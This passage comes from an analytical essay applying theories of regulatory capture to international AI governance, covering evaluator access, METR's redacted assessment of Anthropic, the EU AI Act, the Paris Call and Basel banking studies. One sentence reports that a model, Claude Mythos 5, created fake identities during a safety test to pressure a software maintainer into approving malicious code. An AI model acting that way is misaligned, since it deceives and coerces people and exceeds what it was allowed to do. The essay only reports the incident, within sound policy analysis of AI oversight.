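When the legislature pays the bonus, no favours are exchanged, but the public still pays 6.25 more than it would with an incorruptible agency. Someone who looked only for favours would miss this cost. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules and policies meant to prevent collusion to the part underwater.

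A captured agency may also be better than none. The average extra cost would be 40 with no agency, but 30 or 35 with one that the firm can silence, because that agency still reports high costs truthfully. This resembles what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture.

The American Congress can reward or punish an agency, for example by cutting its budget, changing its jurisdiction or holding embarrassing hearings. International bodies mostly lack such tools. The G7 has no permanent staff to promote, and the experts on a standards committee usually draw their salaries from someone else. A body that cannot pay the bonus of 30 has to accept a blunter rule or find its own information. If it can discover the truth with probability *g* when the agency stays silent, silence saves the firm only (1 − *g*) × 60 on average. The necessary bonus then falls to (1 − *g*) × 30, which is 15 if *g* is one half.

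In AI safety, the hidden cost would be that of making a model safe. A company that could do this cheaply gains if governments think it is expensive, because they will then demand less or offer more in return. Governments can avoid having to estimate this cost by using a blunt rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Officials can count operations much more easily than they can judge danger, although the threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

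In Becker's model, the pressures from rival groups offset one another, but Laffont and Tirole find that these pressures can combine to make regulation worse. In their model, an agency can hide evidence from the legislature but not forge it, so a group has more power if it benefits from the legislature's ignorance.

They admit that a Congress devoted to social welfare is an oversimplification. The assumption is even less realistic across borders, where a successful firm's home government may share in the rent and have little wish to see the evidence.

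### Capture without a bargain

In Laffont and Tirole's model, capture requires a deal, even if only a tacit one. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) removes the deal. The regulator must spend an amount *m* to produce its own estimate of the firm's cost. The government cannot judge the estimate's quality, so it pays the regulator *m* on delivery. The firm offers the regulator a less accurate estimate for free. If the regulator passes this off as its own work, it saves *m*, and the firm keeps a larger rent because the government knows less about its cost.

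Suppose a low-cost firm keeps a rent of 20 when the estimate identifies it correctly and 100 when the estimate is wrong. If the regulator's own estimate is right 90 percent of the time, the average rent is 28. If the firm's estimate is right 60 percent of the time, and the government does not notice the difference, the average is 52. A bonus for delivering a report does not help, since the regulator collects it whoever wrote it. The government would have to pay more and tie the payment to results, and Agrell and Gautier think it may prefer to accept the capture.

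One of their examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose staff shrank from 2,300 to 2,100 between 1971 and 2004 while the workforce it covered doubled. When the agency regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

In another example, which crosses borders, EU law made a new European agency responsible for the common technical code for electricity grids. The grid operators' association started work in July 2009, but the agency was not due to start until March 2011, so the operators were drafting the code before the agency had started work. Companies that write the first draft of an AI testing standard are in a similar position, although a well-informed draft may also be a good one. In her research on pesticides, Rebecca Perlman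 examines a related advantage, which is that firms can choose when to tell regulators what they know.

### Too much information

Firms can also make an agency less well informed by telling it too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts may strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important comment. Comments can be any length, so a rich company can submit large amounts of technical material, which officials must work through and which groups with small budgets cannot afford to check. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this lowers *p* even though the firm has hidden nothing.

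*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in American AI policy. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

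This is useful counter-evidence, but it tests only part of Wagner's argument. Holding length constant removes some of the sheer volume she was worried about. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, and bulky attachments are an obvious way to overload an agency. A count of citations doesn't cover meetings and phone calls either.

The mechanism may work differently in international talks. Negotiators generally have no legal duty to answer every comment, so they can ignore a flood of them more safely than an American agency can. A small country's delegation may have nobody to read the technical annexes and may rely on a summary from a company or a larger delegation.

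### Identity, status and contacts

James Kwak's chapter on the financial crisis, in Carpenter and Moss's 2014 volume, describes how cultural capture happens. Officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people whose wealth or intellect they admire, and people they meet often. Kwak thought these influences matter more when an issue is too complicated to settle on its merits. Policy experts whom Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed about AI also named status as a channel of influence.

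A bonus for reporting cannot fix this kind of capture, because officials who share the firm's view believe they have nothing to report. Colleagues who disagree with them, or advisers from outside the field, might help more.

Frontier AI has a small labour market, and people move between companies and government in both directions. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the British institute that tests advanced models. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined the AI developer Anthropic. Recruits from companies bring expertise that governments badly need, but may also bring the companies' assumptions. Officials who leave for companies may have had a future job in mind while in government, though a move alone does not show that they treated any company leniently.

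Agrell and Gautier report that older research on other industries gave the revolving-door theory weak support. Only a small fraction of officials sought or got jobs in the industry they supervised, but sympathy for the firms was common among junior and middle-ranking staff. That fits cultural capture better than the idea that officials favor firms in return for jobs. AI may be different, because the companies pay much more than governments and want the same few specialists.

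### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about a frontier developer and how much of that they can prove. METR is a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, not a regulator, but like the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, it learned things inside the firm that the public could not.

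According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

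Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could freely state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

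In the model, an agency that has found the truth can prove it. METR, however, could publish only part of the evidence it had seen, so readers have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

The assessment also helps separate technical complexity from dependence on the firm. METR's main measurement, based on a score that combines many tests of ability, gave an acceleration of 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. They had the company's data, so their disagreement came from the technical complexity, and more access alone would not settle it.

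METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That is closer to bookkeeping than to an open scientific problem, although people could disagree about which work belongs in each category. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR depended on the company for the records, and more expertise would not have replaced them.

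METR disclosed some of the pressures that Laffont and Tirole describe. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. An evaluator that needs access also has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody offers it anything, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

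Even so, METR criticised the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that its research was accelerating by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

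In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence in an earlier risk report inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

This record seems inconsistent with an evaluator that has agreed to stay silent in return for some benefit. The redactions do not establish capture either, because Anthropic's reason for them may be sincere and the conclusion it let METR publish gave governments more cause for concern. But a company that controls the evidence can limit what governments can verify without influencing the evaluator.

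### Access by permission and access by law

Government institutes have also tested models by agreement with the companies. In August 2024 the American institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release, and that it would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. No statute required either company to sign. A firm that dislikes the results of voluntary tests can give less access the next time, which lowers *p* for every later model.

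Voluntary tests can still produce unwelcome findings. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's disclosure that, during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

Companies have begun to offer evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that METR's six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and limited its redactions to narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. These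 terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the November assessment, which let it redact anything non-public.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing inspectors inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors have a legal right to be there. They also work every day beside the people they supervise, which is the kind of contact that Kwak thought would make officials sympathetic.

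OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, a promise that nobody outside the company could enforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the access Altman had promised.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it does not have to rely on promises. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the theoretical model, these powers raise *g*, the chance that the rule-maker finds out without anyone's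 cooperation, and make concealment expensive.

The Commission still needs people who can interpret what they see. METR states on its home page that it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also states that AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. So one of the Commission's advisers depends on the companies' goodwill for its other work.

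The law's reach is also uncertain, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and much of METR's evidence concerned models that Anthropic had not released. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR report. Legislators would then have the hard evidence themselves, but they would need someone on their staff who could understand it.

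### What each remedy repairs

The remedies change different parts of the models, so one may leave untouched the problem that another solves.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A legal power to evaluate models | Raises *g*, so silence is worth less to the firm | Officials may lack the skill to use it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Raises *p*, the chance of finding the truth | The company may control what they can publish |
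| Narrower redaction rights | Lets evaluators prove what they found | Some real trade secrets become public |
| Public technical staff | Raises *p* and lowers *m*, the cost of an independent estimate | Staff may share the companies' outlook or want to work there |
| Limits on later jobs with the firm | Raises λ, so favours buy less silence | Recruitment becomes harder |
| Limits on the length of submissions | Raises *p* by saving officials' time | Firms can still choose what to leave out |

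In the worked example, if limits on later jobs raised the firm's spending from two dollars to four for each dollar of value that reached the agency, the necessary bonus would fall from 30 to 15. But Laffont and Tirole note that such limits have drawbacks where industry expertise is scarce. A government that barred its AI specialists from joining a developer for several years might struggle to hire any, and *p* would then fall.

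Of these remedies, technical staff are the hardest for a small country to afford alone. Governments could share them, perhaps through the network of national AI institutes. Shared staff would raise *p* for every member, but if they made a mistaken assumption or adopted one from a company, it would affect every member at once.

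## Institutional theory: when global bodies serve narrow or broad interests

An international body answers to many governments, unlike the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, which answers to one legislature. Its procedures determine who can see a draft, comment on it or object. In *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, political economists at Oxford, built a theory of capture around those procedures and the groups that press for a rule. They think special interests can hijack regulation most easily at the global level, but they don't think capture is inevitable. They wanted to explain why some global rules serve a wide public while others serve a few firms.

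According to institutional theory, whether a global rule serves the common interest depends on supply and demand. Supply is how open and accountable the rule-making body is, and demand is who presses for the rule. Both must be favourable, because an open body achieves little if only one industry takes part, and a popular campaign gets limited results from a body that meets in private.

### The supply side

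Bazin (2010), in a review also called *The Politics of Global Regulation*, explains that supply is extensive where citizens have open forums or some means of control. It is limited where the few forums are exclusive, closed and secretive, like a club. Mattli and Woods look for four features of an extensive supply:

- An open forum lets anyone whom the rule would affect take part, including those who would bear its costs.
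- Due process requires the body to publish drafts, allow time for comments and give reasons for its decisions.
- With several points of access, a group that fails to persuade the drafting committee can still try a ministry, a parliament or an appeal panel.
- Oversight allows someone outside the body to review its work and overturn it.

Suppose a secretariat drafting an accident-reporting rule copies an exemption for near misses from a company's submission. If the secretariat has to publish both the submission and the draft, a journalist can compare the wording. If the rule-making process has several points of access, the company must also defend the exemption to people who never relied on its advice.

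A body can be open at one stage of its work and closed at another. In the same book, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal divide rule-making into agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. Pagliari (2012), in *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?*, cites Andrew Walter's view that implementation suits organised interests better than rule-writing because it is longer, more complex and harder to observe. Firms may therefore accept a strict text and then push for lenient implementation.

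### The demand side

Most people have no reason to think about a technical rule until something goes wrong. A visible failure, such as a shipwreck or a banking crash, lets the public learn without any effort what harm a weak rule does. AI incidents might have the same effect.

Anger fades, though, and negotiations take years, so the people who want change need allies with money, expertise and persistence. These allies may be officials or campaigning organisations, but Mattli and Woods also include companies that would gain from a different rule. An airline wants safe aircraft from its suppliers. A newcomer may want to abolish a rule that protects incumbents. A firm that already meets strict standards at home may want its foreign rivals to bear the same costs, and a careful firm may worry that a careless one will ruin the industry's reputation.

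Stigler's theory gives reason to suspect that a company asking for stricter rules wants to keep new competitors out, whereas Mattli and Woods see such a company as a possible ally of the public. They can both be right about the same company, because its motive does not determine whether the rule serves the public.

The allies also need a shared idea of what is wrong and what kind of rule would fix it. Without one, a coalition of fishermen, insurers and environmentalists may agree that tankers are dangerous but then disagree about the remedy.

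### The four outcomes

Combining the two sides gives four outcomes:

| | Limited supply | Extensive supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow demand** | Pure capture | De facto capture |
| **Broad demand** | Capture with concessions and compromises | Common-interest regulation |

The regulation of shipping safety, the subject of Samuel Barrows's chapter in the book, began close to pure capture. In the 1960s, few people outside the industry paid attention to it, and the UN's maritime agency was widely known as a shipowners' club because the big shipping nations dominated its council. Enforcement was mainly up to the country where a ship was registered, and an owner who disliked one country's inspectors could register the ship in another.

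In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, the maritime authorities of 14 countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. These countries had coasts to protect and could act without permission from the country where a ship was registered. Owners of well-kept ships benefited too, because detention delayed their careless competitors and cost them money. The authorities later published detention records, which helped insurers and cargo owners avoid bad ships. By then both supply and demand had changed, and shipping had moved a long way towards common-interest regulation.

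De facto capture occurs when a body is open to outside participants but hardly anyone except the industry takes part. One example is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards. Berman, in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, notes that Codex admits consumer groups and industry associations as observers on the same formal terms, but that the industry associations vastly outnumber the others. Codex debated the labelling of genetically modified food for twenty years, and Berman attributes most of the opposition to labelling to the power of the biotechnology and food industries. The consumers' view eventually prevailed, so the capture was never complete.

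The remaining outcome is capture with concessions and compromises. Eric Helleiner's chapter on government debt describes something close to it. In November 2001, about a month before Argentina declared its default, the International Monetary Fund's management proposed a treaty-based procedure under which a large majority of a country's creditors could bind the rest. Banks, bondholders and the United States, which has the most votes at the Fund, opposed it. But the creditors conceded a milder reform, partly to prevent the stronger one. They accepted clauses in new bonds that let a majority of holders change the terms.

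The framework's weak point is its account of the common interest. Bazin reports that Mattli and Woods distinguish three schools of thought: idealists, who believe that a public interest exists and can be discovered; rejectionists, who believe there are only private interests; and proceduralists, who identify the public interest with whatever a fair process produces. The framework is closest to the proceduralists. But if a rule counts as serving the common interest because the process was open and the demand broad, then the claim in the bottom right cell of the table is true by definition. To test the theory, a researcher has to judge the outcome separately, as Carpenter and Moss require.

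Bazin criticizes the framework for saying too little about what an institution is and for relying on a market-like view of individuals pursuing their interests. The framework therefore cannot easily account for cultural capture, in which officials who already think like the firms may follow an open procedure correctly and still reach the firms' conclusion.

### Why capture may be easier across borders

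Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, which instructs a ministry, which sends a delegate, who joins a working group. If each of these five links passes on a voter's concern four times out of five, the concern reaches the working group about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company can skip the chain by sending an engineer to talk to the working group directly.

The people affected by an international rule also share no electorate. A Kenyan who dislikes a G7 code of conduct cannot vote against anyone who wrote it. Even citizens of G7 countries elect governments that can blame a bad compromise on the other members. Mattli and Woods add that the media and public officials hold global institutions much less accountable than national ones.

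Taking part in global governance is also expensive. Komesar, Poiares Maduro and colleagues extend Olson's argument about small groups by explaining influence in terms of the costs and benefits of participation. Travel, translation and technical staff cost a consumer group as much as they cost a company, but the company may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

Formally equal access does little to offset this. Durkee's *Industry Lobbying and "Interest Blind" Access Norms at International Organizations* (2017) shows that accredited business associations, such as the World Coal Association, get the same access as the Sierra Club. In other work, Durkee criticises the common assumption that consulting such organisations makes international law more democratic, since many of them exist mainly to lobby for their corporate members. Most of the fifty international organisations in an OECD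 survey cited by Berman also select which groups can take part in their rule-making.

Many countries have laws to control capture, though these do not always work. Berman argues that transnational bodies are largely free of such constraints, even though countries outside them often adopt their decisions. In one such body, drug regulators from the United States, the EU and Japan set approval standards together with associations of companies that make patented drugs. They wrote the standards for new medicines, but regulators elsewhere also applied them to generic copies. According to Berman, experts agree that this was scientifically unjustified, and it burdened generic manufacturers, who originally had no seat on the body. This resembles an entry barrier, but the spread of a standard does not by itself prove that the patent-holding companies intended it.

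### Rival states as a protection

The opposing argument is that a company that has captured one government still has to deal with the others. States compete, and a rule that enriches one country's national champion will usually annoy the countries that have to buy from it. James Madison made a similar argument in 1787 for a large American republic, where he thought a single faction would find it harder to form a majority. Pagliari lists mutual scrutiny between regulators in different countries as a possible remedy for capture.

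How much protection this gives depends on the voting rule. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of winning over any given government, independently of the others, and that every other government votes against the company's wishes. The chances are then as follows:

| Who decides | Company obtains a rule it wants | Company stops a rule it dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 20% | 20% |
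| Seven governments by majority | 3% | 3% |
| Seven governments by consensus | 0.001% | 79% |

Under majority voting, the optimists are right about both directions of capture. Under consensus, the company can rarely obtain an entry barrier, but it can stop an unwelcome rule by persuading any one of the seven governments. Much international AI policy depends on consensus, so rivalry between states protects better against entry-barrier capture than against corrosive capture. A government may also use its veto to weaken a rule instead of blocking it, and the public may not notice.

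When votes are by majority, the assumption of independence favours the optimists' case. Governments copy one another, large ones can offer small ones something in return for support, and a delegation without its own experts may rely on the same company briefing as its neighbours. If all seven governments always voted the same way, they would be as easy to capture as one. Differences of interest therefore protect against capture more than the number of governments does. Such differences exist in AI, because only a few countries have a frontier developer and most are customers.

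### Four AI venues

A body's place in Mattli and Woods's framework shows how exposed it is to capture, not whether anyone has captured it. A body's procedures are also easier to observe than the breadth of demand for its rules. Formal standards committees and the Council of Europe's treaty raise separate questions about who influences the national delegations.

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue have the widest membership of the four venues. All member states can join the Dialogue, and companies can speak there. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, so companies have no seats, though their researchers are eligible. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 allows no more than two experts to have the same nationality or affiliation and requires them all to disclose conflicts of interest. By Mattli and Woods's criteria, supply is fairly extensive.

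Demand at the UN is harder to judge. Many governments without a frontier developer want a say in how AI develops, which points to common-interest regulation. But if few organisations except companies can afford to keep sending specialists, de facto capture would be the better label. Neither label fits well, because the panel and the Dialogue do not make rules. A company could still gain influence there over which dangers governments take seriously, and that would affect rules that other bodies write later.

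The network of national AI institutes started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members. Officials and government scientists run joint tests and work out common methods, mostly in closed meetings, and publish some of the results. Companies are not members, but the institutes have depended heavily on them for permission to test their models, and the companies' staff know those models best.

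Supply in the network is therefore limited. Demand also looks narrow, since few people outside the field care about test methods. This provisionally places the network under pure capture. That may be too harsh, because the institutes' scientists have professional reasons to find faults and their methods do not bind any company. If governments wrote those methods into law, many more groups would care about them, and demand would broaden.

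The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose models was the most open process of the four. Independent experts chaired the working groups, nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment, and the chairs published three drafts before the final text. This suggests extensive supply and fairly broad demand, and so common-interest regulation. But the chairs also held separate workshops for model developers, who had more resources to follow every meeting than a small charity did. If the important decisions depended on those workshops, the process was closer to de facto capture. Only comparing the drafts with the developers' requests could show whether this happened.

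The Paris Call for AI safety and security, dated 9 November 2026, gave companies a more formal role than any of the other venues did, because they signed it alongside governments. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, and others may still join.

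In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories justify including companies on the grounds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* describes talks held in Paris and online with about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI companies. French President Emmanuel Macron said that participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

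The Call is weaker than that summary might suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it promises shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts, but outside testing only "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak to be effective. Companies may have asked for the softer wording, which could make this a case of corrosive capture. But a government may also have wanted it, or Macron may have overstated the agreement. Only the successive drafts, or someone who was present, could show which explanation is right.

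The Call's stated aims also make capture harder to assess. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Wide availability can conflict with safety, for example when a company publishes a powerful model that anyone can modify. A critic who accused the companies of diverting the Call from its purpose would first have to decide which aim should take priority.

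Supply was limited, since only a small, selected group took part in the talks. Demand was somewhat broader, because the signatories included governments without a leading developer, companies with different business models and some independent organisations. Capture with concessions and compromises is probably the best fit, and the promised shutdown mechanisms would be one of the concessions. If the companies had planned to build those mechanisms anyway, they conceded little, and the Call would be closer to pure capture.

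Nobody can veto a declaration that is open to willing signatories, but those who dislike it can decline to sign. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the ten companies that signed, only Mistral and Cohere are headquartered in countries whose governments also signed.

### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed giving a public-interest group formal powers, whereas most proposals for making a body more open would only let more people comment. They started from a dilemma facing national agencies that enforce rules on business. A regulator and a firm cooperate best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but familiarity also makes capture and corruption easier. Rotating the inspectors reduces that danger but destroys much of the cooperation.

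Their proposal, which they call tripartism, would give the group three rights. It could see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute the firm if the regulator did not. Most Australian states had already done something similar for workplace safety. An elected union representative could accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the inspection, receive the report and pursue a violation that the inspector had not acted on.

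A pollution example that Ayres and Braithwaite take from the political scientist John Scholz helps to show what the group adds. Each cell gives the sulphur removed in a year and the firm's cost:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades the rules** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

An uncaptured agency cares only about the tons. A captured agency also gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to the firm's interests. If $1 million is worth as much as 25 tons, the firm's four outcomes can be scored as 100 and 50 in the top row and 125 and 75 in the bottom row. When the firm evades the rules, the agency values staying flexible at

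(1 − α) × 50 + α × 125 = 50 + 75α,

and being strict at 75. So it will tolerate evasion if α is above one third.

Some sympathy for the firm is useful. When the firm cooperates, the agency values strictness at 125 − 75α and flexibility at 100. If α is below one third, the agency is tempted to impose extra demands on a firm that has done its part, and the firm may then stop cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite use the term "efficient capture" for sympathy that removes this temptation. It would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because it serves the public. In this example, though, the same weight that leads the agency to treat honest firms fairly also makes it lenient with firms that cheat.

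Suppose that a public-interest group can expose or embarrass an agency that tolerates evasion, and that the agency minds this as much as losing 15 tons. Tolerance is then worth 35 + 75α to the agency, which exceeds 75 only if α is above about 0.53. If α is between 0.33 and 0.53, the agency treats honest firms reasonably and still punishes cheats. If the firm expects to deal with the agency for many years, it has a reason to cooperate.

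The proposal would need changes before it could work for international AI rules. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it to enforce rules that a legislature had already settled, and thought that rule-making would need more than one group to take part. A right to sue is also of little use when the text is voluntary. The civil society organisations that signed the Paris Call, for example, cannot take a developer to court for breaking it. Governments could still give such groups the evidence that officials see and a place in the negotiations.

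Ayres and Braithwaite accept that firms can capture the group too, and that another guardian appointed to watch it could also be captured. They propose instead to make the group's seat contestable. Several groups would compete for the seat, candidates within each group would compete to fill it, and all of their members could see the information about regulatory deals. A representative who sold out would then risk exposure by a rival who wanted the seat.

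*Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their remedies are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. A group may also sway a regulator towards its own cause without industry's help. Pagliari notes that critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of being too close to environmental groups, and that a contributor to his volume worries about large corporate customers influencing energy regulators.

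Competition for the seat would be hard to arrange in AI because few independent groups can examine a frontier model, and some depend on developers for access. Funding can also create ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a major donor to AI safety organisations. A government choosing a representative would want to know this, although it does not show that any of these organisations has softened its views. A challenger would also need enough money to hire its own specialists. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base or information base, and they wanted the state to pay for the expertise.

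## Statistical tests and case histories from older global regimes

Theories of capture are easiest to test on a global body old enough to have left drafts, consultation responses and retired officials willing to talk. Most of the evidence concerns the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central bankers and bank supervisors have met since 1974. Its best-known rules are capital requirements, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders, whose money absorbs losses. Large banks tend to resist high requirements because borrowing is cheaper. The Committee negotiated the Basel II package between 1999 and 2004 and replaced much of it with Basel III after the 2008 financial crisis.

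### Early access to the drafting

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, adds timing to Mattli and Woods's framework. Decisions made early in a negotiation become hard to reverse because regulators and firms invest time and money in them. The groups that know most about the agenda, usually through personal contacts, arrive first and therefore have the most influence. They lose this advantage if well-informed legislators can reject the agreement afterwards. Few legislators understand capital requirements, so Lall expected the groups that arrived first to prevail.

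To test this, Lall used process tracing, which means reconstructing events from documents and interviews to see whether each step the theory predicts took place. The early arrival was the Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby for large banks, which had set up a committee to advise on Basel II before negotiations began. Since 1997 it had wanted banks to be allowed to estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. The Basel Committee's first draft, in 1999, covered the idea in only a few paragraphs, but the second, in 2001, set it out in detail.

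Small banks, which could not afford such models, learned of the change from the second draft. An official of an American small-bank association told Lall that the approach was by then "already set in stone". Objections from India, China and South Africa also came too late. In the Committee's 2006 impact study, banks using the most advanced method could reduce their capital by up to 26.7 percent, while banks using the standard method needed 1.7 percent more.

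Regulators are unlikely to have wanted the models all along, since economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted in 1998 that the banks' methods were good enough. But Lall set out to explain why Basel II missed its aims, and so examined provisions on which the large banks had mostly won. The study therefore cannot show how often they lose. The groups that arrived early were also rich and expert, which makes the effect of timing hard to separate from that of resources. Studying a poor group that arrived early, or a rich one that arrived late, would test the effect of timing better.

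### What banks asked for and what they got

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, examined the same accord through archives and interviews and reached a more cautious conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the regulators but did not always influence them, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

The article grew out of a doctoral thesis, Young's *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), which studied successful and unsuccessful lobbying campaigns, some international and others in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain or the United States. Young combined process tracing with regression and fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with success. Such an analysis could show, for example, that campaigns succeed when an industry is united and the issue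 is obscure, although neither condition is enough alone.

Young found several conditions that a campaign needed to succeed, but none was enough on its own. Only one combination was sufficient, and it was fragile. Conflict between businesses strongly affected the results. This fits Moss and Carpenter's suggestion that firms can unite more easily behind lighter rules than behind an entry barrier.

Lall and Young disagree partly because they had different starting points. Lall worked back from disappointing rules, while Young started from attempts to change the rules. Young's approach is better for judging how often lobbying succeeds, and Lall's is better for seeing how successful lobbying works. In a later article, *Policy takers or policy makers?*, Young concludes that financial groups shape policy some of the time, but less than many accounts suggest.

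### Inferring influence from outcomes

Like Carpenter and Moss, Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, complain that researchers infer capture from favourable outcomes, in this case for banks. Commain (2022), in *When Does Finance Win?*, counts a policy shift as influence only if it went the way a group wanted and the group's lobbying caused it. For 29 issues in Basel III, Commain compared the original proposals with the final rules and used text analysis to work out what each group had wanted. These comparisons can show that a policy moved in a group's favour, but it is much harder to establish that lobbying caused the change.

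One difficulty is that firms choose which rules to lobby on. Suppose regulators propose 100 rules and would soften 20 of them even without lobbying. If firms guess which 20 and lobby on those and ten others, they will appear to succeed two-thirds of the time without having influenced anything. The bias can also run the other way. A firm that lobbies only on the hardest issues may have a poor record even though its lobbying caused the few successes it had.

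Firms may also ask for more than they want. Suppose a draft rule gives AI developers 10 days to report an accident, and a company that would be content with 30 days asks for 60. If the final rule allows 30, the deadline has moved 20 of the 50 days requested, and a researcher would record 40 percent success even though the company got everything it wanted. Regulators can similarly publish a stricter draft than they expect to keep, which makes the final rule look like a retreat.

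A firm may have influenced a rule even if the rule never changed, just as it may agree with a regulator without having influenced the outcome. Officials who expect a fierce objection may leave a requirement out of the first draft, and a study that begins with that draft will not detect this influence.

### Leaked positions

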